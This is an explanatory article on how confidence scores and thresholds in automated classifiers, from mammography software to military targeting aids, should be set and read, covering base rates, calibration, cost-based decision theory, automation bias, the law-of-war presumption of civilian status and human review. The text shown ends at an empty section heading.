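# Confidence thresholds in automated classifiers used for life-and-death decisions, and how operators read them

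## Scores, thresholds and what a confidence figure means

An automated classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to a category. It might label a mammogram "suspicious", a hospital patient "sepsis likely", or an object in a drone image "military vehicle". Hospitals, emergency services, security checkpoints and armed forces use classifiers to support life-and-death decisions. Most classifiers produce a score rather than a direct yes or no. The score is a number that normally rises with the strength of the evidence for the category. The developer or the user sets a threshold (or cut-off), and the system flags, displays or acts on any case that scores at or above it. The operator is the person who sees the output and then decides or advises, such as a radiologist, a dispatcher, a baggage screener, an intelligence analyst or a member of a weapons crew. How well this arrangement works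 depends on where the threshold is set and how the operator interprets the output.

### From an image to a decision

Transpara is a program for reading mammograms. The FDA (2024), the American regulator of medical devices, cleared its version 2.1.0. Its algorithms, trained on biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue, mark suspicious regions in X-ray images of the breast and score each one from 1 to 100. The program also scores the whole exam from 1 to 10, or places it in one of three categories labelled low, intermediate and elevated. It sends these results to the hospital's workstation, where other companies' software displays them. The radiologist may look at the results before, during or after reading the images, but under the terms of the clearance should not base decisions about a patient's care on them alone.

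A confidence display is anything on the operator's screen that shows how strongly the system's output supports a category. It can be a number, a word, a colour, a mark on the image or a list of possible answers. A display usually gives less information than the score behind it. The word "elevated", for example, does not show whether the exam's score cleared the cut-off narrowly or by a wide margin.

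Some systems apply no cut-off. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the American standards institute that tests face-recognition programs, distinguishes two uses by their thresholds. The threshold is above zero for identification, which removes weak matches, but zero for investigation, so the program returns its best candidates however poor they are and a human examiner must reject the wrong ones.

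### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 cases and 100 of them are real, such as 100 cancers among 10,000 mammograms. The share of real cases among all cases, here 1%, is the base rate, which medical writers call prevalence. Suppose also that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the real cases, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the other cases unflagged.

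| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 (15.4%) are real. This share is the positive predictive value, the figure an operator needs when looking at a flag. It is low because cases that are not real outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among them produces more than five times as many false flags as true ones. The absence of a flag is much more reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged cases are real, or about one in 940.

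### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more real cases. The FDA summary for Transpara gives the program's sensitivity on ordinary digital mammograms at three cut-offs. The last three columns of the table below apply those rates to 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real.

| Transpara setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Share of flags that are real |
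|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive mode | 97.4% | 70% | 97 | 2,970 | 3.2% |
| Specific mode | 95.2% | 80% | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% |
| Elevated risk | 80.8% | 97% | 81 | 297 | 21.4% |

All three rows describe the same program. At its strictest setting, it flags 2,673 fewer healthy women and misses 16 more cancers than at its loosest.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold, with one point for each. The vertical axis is sensitivity, and the horizontal axis is the share of not-real cases that the system wrongly flags (100% minus specificity). The three Transpara settings lie at 30%, 20% and 3% on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen case that is not real (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance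 evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). A classifier that cannot tell the two kinds of case apart has an AUC of 0.5, a perfect one has an AUC of 1, and Transpara's was 0.960.

The curve shows the available trade-offs but not which one to choose. That depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and decision theory provides a formula for the choice. The curve also leaves out the base rate. In the digital mammograms on which the company tested Transpara, 750 of 5,730 exams had cancer, about 13%. At the strictest setting, roughly 80% of the flagged exams in such a collection would be cancers, compared with 21% where one woman in a hundred has the disease. A radiologist who relied on the figure from the test collection would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged exam in a screening clinic showed cancer.

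### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of the cases it marks 80% are real. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) gives the formal condition that, for every value of p, the proportion of correct predictions among those made with confidence p should equal p.

The next table divides the 10,000 cases into four groups by score. The first three rows contain the 585 flagged cases. Two classifiers sort the cases into the same groups but show different confidence figures for them.

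| Cases in group | Real cases | Share real | Figure from a calibrated classifier | Figure from an overconfident one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| 70 | 21 | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| 490 | 49 | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Because both classifiers rank the cases in the same order, their ROC curves are identical, and with suitable thresholds they flag the same 585 cases. But when an operator sees "90%" from the overconfident classifier, the chance that the case is real is 30%. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model for ovarian tumours. If every probability it gives were divided by 100, the area under its ROC curve would not change, but a woman at extreme risk of cancer would be advised against advanced surgery.

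Researchers check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated confidence; a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. They often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency across bins of cases, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The average can mislead when actual positives are rare. For the overconfident classifier in the table, it is about 7.5 percentage points, because the unflagged cases, where the gap is small, make up 94% of the total. Among the flagged cases, the ones an operator looks at, the average gap is about 50 points.

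Minderer and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that some families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so poor calibration is not a fixed property of neural networks. Simpler models can also be poorly calibrated. *Calibration*, by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), compares two British models that predict heart disease over ten years. In a test on 2 million patients, the areas under their curves were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the usual cut-off of 20% risk it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

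Calibration can also fail under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of development or testing. Disease may be rarer in the new setting, referral habits may change, or a different machine may take the measurements. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that researchers built on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease, and then tried in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, although the higher rate of disease would lead one to expect underestimates, and its predictions were too extreme. The base rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the direction of the error, which can be determined only from local data. Developers often do not check calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning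 models omit it more often than any other measure of performance.

### Four meanings of "90%"

A figure of 90% beside a case looks like a probability. It may be one of at least four things.

A confidence figure may be a raw score on an arbitrary scale that runs to 100. In face recognition, for example, *What is the match score and what should my threshold be*, a help page from the system maker Digital Barriers, explains that the company's scores run from -1.0 to 1.0, in practice from about -0.1 to 0.85, and that the score "is not a percentage value". Other comparison algorithms use entirely different ranges. A developer could easily rescale any of these scores to run from 0 to 100 and add a percent sign, but that would not make the result a probability.

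A confidence figure may be a calibrated probability, or at least be intended as one. Allix5, a mammography program, gives a percentage probability that a woman has breast cancer or will develop it within five years, according to Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA device records. Such probabilities can be checked separately for different groups of patients. Innolitics' record of the tests lists calibration as "Not Demonstrated" for women under 50, women of 65 and over, Asian patients and patients with breast implants. That may reflect small numbers of patients as much as wrong figures, but the same percentage is still better supported for some women than for others.

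A confidence figure may be a rank. According to the Innolitics record, the developers of an earlier version of Transpara adjusted ("calibrated", in the record's wording) its 1-to-10 exam score so that about a tenth of cancer-free mammograms received each score. A score of 10 places an exam among the most suspicious, but about a tenth of healthy women also receive it, or 990 women in the 10,000-case example. Even if all 100 cancers scored 10, only about 9% of the exams with that score would be cancers.

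A confidence figure may also describe the system as a whole and give no information about the individual case. The FDA (2024) summary for ProFound Detection 4.0, a competitor of Transpara, includes two different percentages that can both be 90%. The "Certainty of Finding" is a relative score from 0% to 100% for each marked spot. The sensitivity is measured over the whole test collection, and was 90%, with a specificity of 59%, when the program had no earlier images to compare. With those two rates and a base rate of 1%, about 2% of flagged cases would be real.

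Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is an even worse guide. The classifier in the 10,000-case example is right 95% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time without finding anyone. Patrick Grother, who ran NIST's face-recognition tests, told GCN (2018), a magazine on government technology, that accuracy cannot be expressed as a single percentage; testers plot two error rates against each other instead.

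### Automation bias and automation neglect

In this example, a case has a 1% chance of being real before the classifier runs. A flag raises that chance to 15.4%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.1%. If an operator with no other information treats a flag as near certainty, they give it too much weight, an error called automation bias. If they act as though the chance were still 1%, they give it too little, which is called automation neglect.

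Aviation researchers were the first to distinguish two forms of automation bias. During the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center and San Jose State University, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied how people work with the automated aids then spreading through airliner cockpits. They worried that devices meant to reduce human error might create new kinds of it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a series of these studies, defines a commission error as following an automated instruction or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. *Automation bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, traced both errors to a mental shortcut in which the pilot relies on the machine's cue instead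 of looking at the instruments and thinking about what they show.

Related research examined complacency, in which operators monitor a usually reliable machine less closely. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias through attention. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Researchers have not settled whether complacency and automation bias are separate phenomena, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025).

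Neglect of automation has an equally long history under other names. Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is using it too little. Two related terms describe what operators do from moment to moment. Compliance is acting when the system alarms, and reliance is staying at ease when it is silent. A crew tired of false alarms may stop complying but continue to rely on the system, still assuming there is no threat when it is silent.

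*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, uses the usual working definitions, in which over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both are easy to count once the right answer is known, but they depend only on whether the advice was correct, not on whether following it was reasonable. An operator who sensibly follows a classifier that outperforms unaided judgment will sometimes accept wrong advice, which these definitions count as over-reliance. Deciding whether the operator gave the output too much weight requires knowing what else was on the screen, how well the classifier performed on similar cases, and how much harm a mistake in either direction would have caused.

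### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Decision theory can show where a threshold should sit, given the error rates, the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error, but it cannot show how people respond to a flag. Controlled experiments can measure that response because the experimenter changes only the display. However, their conditions differ from real work, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and no lives are at stake in a laboratory task. Tests of a program alone measure the classifier but not the operator. The ProFound study, for example, involved no physician and used a collection in which 26% of the cases were cancers. Hospital records cover real patients and staff, but a change in outcomes after a system arrives may have other causes unless a trial assigned the system at random. Accident inquiries can use logs and witnesses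 to reconstruct a single decision minute by minute, but they cannot show how often crews misjudge a display, because they begin from a disaster and do not cover the occasions when a crew rightly trusted or overrode it. Journalistic and official investigations of targeting cover practices on which armed forces publish little, but they depend heavily on which witnesses speak and which documents emerge.

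## Decision theory: where the threshold should go

The best threshold depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Let p be the probability that a case is real, C_FP the harm from a false alarm and C_FN the harm from a miss. Harm can include pain, lost time, lost money or deaths. If correct decisions do no harm, the best threshold follows in four steps.

1. Acting on a case is a mistake only if the case is not real, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP.
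2. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if the case is real, so the expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN.
3. Acting is at least as good as not acting when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN.
4. Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives the rule: act when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times worse, as it might be for an alert that only sends a nurse to the bedside, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among 20 patients who each have a 5% chance of being ill, acting on all of them produces an average of 19 false alarms, and acting on none produces an average of one miss, which is equally harmful. If a false alarm is 19 times worse than a miss, as one might judge when the action is a strike on a person, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%.

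It can therefore be right to act as though a case is real when it probably is not. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that blocks a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan's version of the rule also allows for the costs of correct decisions, such as the pain of a biopsy for a woman who does have cancer. C_FP is then the extra cost of acting rather than not acting when the case is not real, and C_FN is the extra cost of not acting rather than acting when it is real.

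The costs can also vary by case. In Elkan's card example, the bank loses the whole amount of a fraudulent payment it approves, so the threshold for refusing a payment is about 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. Similarly, a radar contact that could be a full airliner should have a higher threshold than one that could only be an unmanned aircraft.

### The medical version

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out a medical version of the rule, developed by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who does not. The doctor should treat when p is above 1 / (1 + B/H). This is the same formula, with H in place of C_FP and B in place of C_FN.

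Pauker and Kassirer then added the option of testing first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, where its result can change the decision.

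A classifier is a test in this sense. Take the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and suppose a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm, so that action is justified when a case has more than a 5% chance of being real. If running the program costs nothing, the two thresholds are base rates of about 0.3% and 33%. Below 0.3%, even a flagged case is too unlikely to be real to justify action, and above 33%, even an unflagged case is likely enough to justify it.

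Doctors have not used the model widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute this to calculated thresholds that looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Their explanations for the gap include regret, which the standard theory leaves out, and patients who weigh harms and benefits differently. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a drug example to show how much this weighing matters. The drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking above a 10% risk of heart attack. For a patient who thinks the side effect is twice as bad as a heart attack, the threshold is 20%.

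### Net benefit

The same ratio can be used to compare classifiers, or several settings of one classifier. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method, decision curve analysis, in 2006. With n cases and a threshold probability t, its central quantity is:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor equals C_FP / C_FN and sets how much each false positive counts against a true positive. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. To that doctor, a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy offsets a ninth of a cancer found. In the example that Vickers and colleagues use, 10 of every 100 men have such a cancer. Doing a biopsy on everyone then has a net benefit of 10 − 90/9, or zero. A test with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds four cancers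 and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of three cancers per 100 men. A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients weigh missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies differently.

The next table applies the formula to the three Transpara settings, again for 10,000 women of whom 100 have cancer. It assumes that every flag leads to further examination, with no radiologist in between. The figures are net cancers found, and flagging no one scores zero.

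| Setting | Miss 19 times worse (t = 5%) | Miss 199 times worse (t = 0.5%) | Miss 999 times worse (t = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated risk | 65 | 79 | 81 |
| Specific mode | −9 | 85 | 93 |
| Sensitive mode | −59 | 82 | 94 |
| Flag everyone | −421 | 50 | 90 |

Each setting is the best choice for some ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm. The ratio at which loosening the threshold becomes worthwhile depends only on the flags it adds. Moving from "elevated risk" to "specific mode" finds about 14 more cancers and adds 1,683 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 117 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving on to "sensitive mode" requires a ratio of about 450. Specific mode produces about 21 false alarms per cancer found overall, but that average is misleading here because it mixes strong flags with the weak ones that the looser threshold adds.

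### Capacity, detection targets and defaults

People often choose a threshold without weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. A clinic may follow up as many cases as its staff can handle, a regulator may require a minimum detection rate, or a user may keep the vendor's setting. Each choice still implies a ratio between the two harms. The calibrated classifier in the earlier example gave 25 of 10,000 cases an 80% chance of being real, 70 a 30% chance, 490 a 10% chance and 9,415 a 0.1% chance. The table shows which cases each policy would flag and what ratio would justify it.

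| Policy | Cases flagged | How many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Default cut-off of 50% | 25 | 1 |
| Staff can handle 25 cases | 25 | 0.25 to 2.3 |
| Staff can handle 95 cases | 95 | 2.3 to 9 |
| Staff can handle 585 cases | 585 | 9 to 940 |
| Detect at least 90% of real cases | 585 | 9 to 940 |
| Detect at least 95% of real cases | about 5,300 | 940 |

A capacity limit can be justified because, when staff are fully occupied, a false alarm takes up their time and keeps them from helping someone else, so C_FP is higher than it looks. But staff size is itself a decision. A hospital that cuts its response team's capacity from 585 cases to 95 lowers the implied cost of a missed patient, even if no one there has changed their mind about how much preventing a death matters.

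Meeting a higher detection target can produce many more false alarms, and the target does not show how many. In the table, raising the target from 90% to 95% finds five more real cases and adds about 4,700 false alarms. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends fixing a sensitivity target in advance and choosing the cut-off to meet it, and gives cut-offs of 0.245, 0.050 and 0.135 for three image collections. If the scores were probabilities, these cut-offs would imply that a missed infection is about 3, 19 and 6 times as bad as a false alarm, but the paper publishes no calibration figures to support that reading. It also warns that the cut-offs are specific to their datasets.

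The most common default threshold is 0.5. Elkan notes that standard learning programs use it implicitly because they are designed to maximise accuracy. If scores are calibrated, 0.5 is the right threshold only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true of life-and-death decisions. If they are not, a score of 0.5 can correspond to a different probability. *Attention-Driven CNNs as a Strong Default for HER2 Prediction from DCE-MRI* describes a program that predicts from scans whether a breast tumour carries the HER2 protein. The developers trained it on batches in which half the cases were positive, although only about 24% of their patients' tumours were. If its scores were calibrated on those batches, a score of 0.5 meant a 24% chance among the patients, and using the default amounted to treating a miss as about three times as bad as a false alarm. The developers raised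 the threshold to 0.7.

### When the base rate changes

That adjustment is an instance of a general correction for how common real cases are. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are real, and it gives a case 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds in the test set were even, so the evidence in the image multiplied them by nine. Where 1% of cases are real, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8.3%. The same displayed 90% would mean 50% where 10% of cases are real, and 0.9% where 0.1% are.

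The threshold must also change if the display is uncorrected. In the 1% setting, an operator who wants to act at a true probability of 5% should wait until the display reads 84%. To act at a true probability of 95%, the operator should wait for 99.95%, and few displays show enough digits to distinguish that from 99%.

Elkan proved the correction for any pair of base rates. The proof assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that positive cases look the same in both places, as do negative cases. Using the correction also requires knowing the new base rate. A hospital can estimate it from its records, but an army that scores a city's inhabitants for membership of an armed group may have no independent count of the group's members.

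In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical imaging tasks with balanced calibration data, then tested them on samples in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Without correction for the new base rates, calibration worsened as the imbalance grew, and cut-offs tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Correcting the probabilities reduced the expected cost of decisions by 25% on average, counting both kinds of error as equally bad. Only one of 53 research papers that had used the same data explicitly mentioned recalibration.

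Accuracy alone may not reveal a loss of calibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a worked example in which a changed base rate raises the calibration error from 0.01 to 0.15 while accuracy falls only modestly. The guide also cites research by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 labelled cases from the new setting restored most of the lost calibration.

### When the images change

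The correction fails when real cases themselves look different. A well-known military example is a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25% of the time and, in Simpson's words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

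The sensor and the viewing angle had changed in this test, so there was no reason to expect a missile to look as it had before, and no formula could have restored the figures. A lower base rate could in principle produce the same numbers, since a calibrated 90% from a test set in which half the cases are real falls to 25% where about 3.6% are. The test is weak evidence because Simpson's spoken account gave no number of images and did not explain how the testers had measured accuracy or confidence. An article that Air Force Times carried in March 2026 also exaggerated the result by placing the 25% "in real conditions".

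There is now better evidence on how confidence behaves when images change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the later work closest to the Air Force's problem, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model to recognise types of landscape, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Confidence fell much less, and under the heaviest cloud the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 32 to 82 percentage points across the models.

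Lehmann and colleagues also tried the usual fixes. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on familiar data, left the error of the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images at about 40 points under moderate cloud. Setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence did not help under severe corruption either, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence. The corruptions were synthetic, and the researchers did not retrain the underlying models, so a system built for one task might do better.

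Results on other images are more encouraging. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real-world changes in the images, such as new hospital scanners and different laboratory stains. Models that started from large pretrained ones stayed better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped further. For single models, including some unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the calibration correction also helped. Better calibration under changed conditions often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so a developer has to decide which conditions matter more.

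Newer models may not start out overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent designs were underconfident on ordinary photographs. Corrupting the pictures lowered accuracy more than confidence, which cancelled some of the underconfidence and improved calibration. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand could therefore make calibration worse on corrupted pictures. Under heavy corruption, one of the models was worse calibrated with every correction they tried than with none. On medical images, newer designs were not consistently better calibrated than older ones.

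These studies found that confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy when conditions change, but they differ on the size of the effect. Good calibration on familiar images is a poor predictor of its size. A modern classifier will not necessarily repeat the Air Force result, but only a test under the new conditions can rule that out.

A new threshold can fix such a system only if the system still ranks cases correctly. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* describes a program that detects an irregular heartbeat. On recordings from the 1970s, its average predicted probability was 19.7%, against a true rate of 8.9%. It still ranked the patients in that group better than those in any other, so a corrected threshold can compensate for the inflated probabilities. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* studies programs that detect heart murmurs. Resetting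 the threshold changed very little on one outside collection, where even the best programs separated normal from abnormal recordings poorly.

Formal guarantees have the same limit. At a US Army workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth explained conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the true one in, say, 95% of cases. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. It is also an average, so the set could miss the true label every time for a group that makes up less than 5% of the population.

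### Can lives go into a cost ratio?

One objection to the cost formula is that nobody can supply the numbers. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, uses net benefit but concedes that in most applications the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are impossible to measure. A deeper, moral objection is that the harms fall on different people. Setting a ratio between a civilian killed by mistake and a soldier killed by a fighter the system missed means treating the two deaths as exchangeable, and many people deny that they are.

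Every threshold implies a ratio of harms, even if nobody has stated one: on calibrated scores, a threshold of t treats a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, and so treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Some threshold is also necessary. Vickers and colleagues observe that if a model gives a risk of 40%, nobody can use it to make a decision without knowing whether 40% is high or low.

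This answers the complaint about measurement fairly well, since doctors can ask how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer instead of measuring the harm of missing it. It answers the moral objection less well, because the implied ratio describes the trade-off in a policy without showing that the trade-off is permissible or that anyone reasoned in those terms. A commander who requires near certainty before a strike may do so out of duty to the person targeted, and would not relax that requirement because misses had become more harmful. The calculation is still useful for finding inconsistencies. If one ward's alarm implies a ratio of 2 and another's implies a ratio of 900 for the same illness, someone should be able to explain why.

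### The doubt rule in the law of war

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) makes a similar presumption for objects such as houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article expresses the level of doubt as a probability, and governments and lawyers disagree on how to interpret them.

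Taken literally, the rule forbids an attack if there is any doubt. That would set the threshold at 100%, which a calibrated classifier would almost never reach and few human identifications would meet. Britain rejected this reading when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. It declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. The British reading resembles the decision-theory formula, since greater danger to the troops makes a miss more harmful and lowers the threshold.

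Others have used a standard of reasonableness. In the Galić case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the target was a combatant. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, held that the standard is not that of a criminal trial and depends on how much certainty is reasonably achievable in the circumstances. In the simple formula, better information changes p but not the threshold. Pauker and Kassirer's version includes the option of gathering more information first, which raises the threshold for acting at once. A drone crew that can safely keep watching for another hour therefore needs a higher probability to justify striking now than a patrol under fire does.

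The United States is not a party to the Protocol. Its Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* long denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision reversed this and directed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. One can read that wording as a rule about evidence more than about probability. On that reading, knowing that most men in a district are fighters would not justify attacking one of them without specific information about him.

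None of these readings yields an agreed threshold. A threshold of 50% would treat killing a civilian as no worse than sparing a fighter, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status, but the law does not specify how far above 50% the threshold should be. Any threshold would apply to the probability that the person is a fighter, which can be far from the score on the screen. For example, if 1% of the people scored are fighters, a score of 90% that was calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and not corrected for the lower base rate, means a chance of about one in twelve that the person is a fighter, which counts as doubt under any of these readings.

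## Decision theory: how a human reviewer changes the best threshold

The formulas in the last section assume that every flag leads straight to action, but usually a person reviews the flag first. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example flags 585 of 10,000 cases, 90 of them real, and a reviewer confirms 80% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones.

| How the reviewer handles flags | Real cases acted on | False alarms acted on | Share of actions that are right |
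|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every flag | 72 | about 50 | 59% |
| Approves half unread | 81 | about 272 | 23% |
| Approves all unread | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |

Reading every flag nearly quadruples the share of actions that are right, but the reviewer also rejects 18 real cases that the classifier had found. Approving half the flags unread loses most of that gain. About 248 false alarms pass in the unread half alone, five times as many as a careful reviewer would let through from the whole list. An organisation could describe either practice as human review, so reported review times matter in disputes over AI-assisted targeting.

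### The best threshold for the pair

Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so that action is justified when a case has more than a 20% chance of being real. If the classifier works alone and its scores are calibrated, it should flag only the 95 cases with a 30% or 80% chance. The next table compares the total harm at that setting with the total at the looser setting, which flags 585 cases. Each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 4, and the totals leave out the reviewer's time.

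| | 95 flags | 585 flags |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 290 | 535 |
| Reviewer reads half, approves the rest unread | 282 | 348 |
| Reviewer reads every flag | 274 | 162 |

Choosing the threshold well requires knowing how the reviewer will behave. Without review, the strict setting is better. With a careful reviewer, the loose setting is much better, because the reviewer removes most of the extra false alarms but cannot recover a case the classifier never flagged. The strict setting is better again once the reviewer approves about a third of the flags without reading them.

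*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed this problem for airliner cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to get the best detection and false-alarm rates from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and the operator together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account. Their analysis gives more support for a strict threshold than the table does. According to the summary in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), the operator and alarm together may outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low. The loose threshold does best in the table because the reviewer there is equally accurate however many flags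 arrive.

A reviewer also changes the best threshold when a false alarm is worse than a missed case. If it is 19 times worse, action requires a 95% chance that the case is real. The classifier's strongest group has only an 80% chance, so the classifier alone should flag nothing. But this reviewer is eight times as likely to confirm a real case as a false one, so a confirmation raises the odds from 4:1 to 32:1, or a 97% chance. The 25 cases in that group are therefore worth flagging only if someone will check them. If the reviewer approves them without reading them, one in five will be wrong.

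### When both make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the classifier and the reviewer make errors independently, so the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless case that the classifier wrongly flagged than any other harmless case. That is doubtful when both use the same image. A ragged edge on a benign lump can lead a radiologist to mistake it for cancer, and can lead the classifier to flag it too.

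Suppose the reviewer therefore confirms half of the false flags instead of a tenth. The confirmed flags then include 72 real cases and about 248 false alarms, so 23% of actions are right. That is no better than approving half the flags unread, although this reviewer read them all. In the example with the 95% requirement, a confirmation would now raise the chance that a case is real from 80% to only 86%.

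Testing the reviewer separately might not reveal the problem. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 10% of all 9,900 harmless cases makes 990 errors, and the 248 false flags could easily be among them. In the worst case, all 495 false flags are among them. Then only 13% of actions are right, which is worse than having no reviewer, because the reviewer still rejects some real cases. Reviewers help most when they have information the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history or a second sensor's reading.

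### Two cut-offs for one operator

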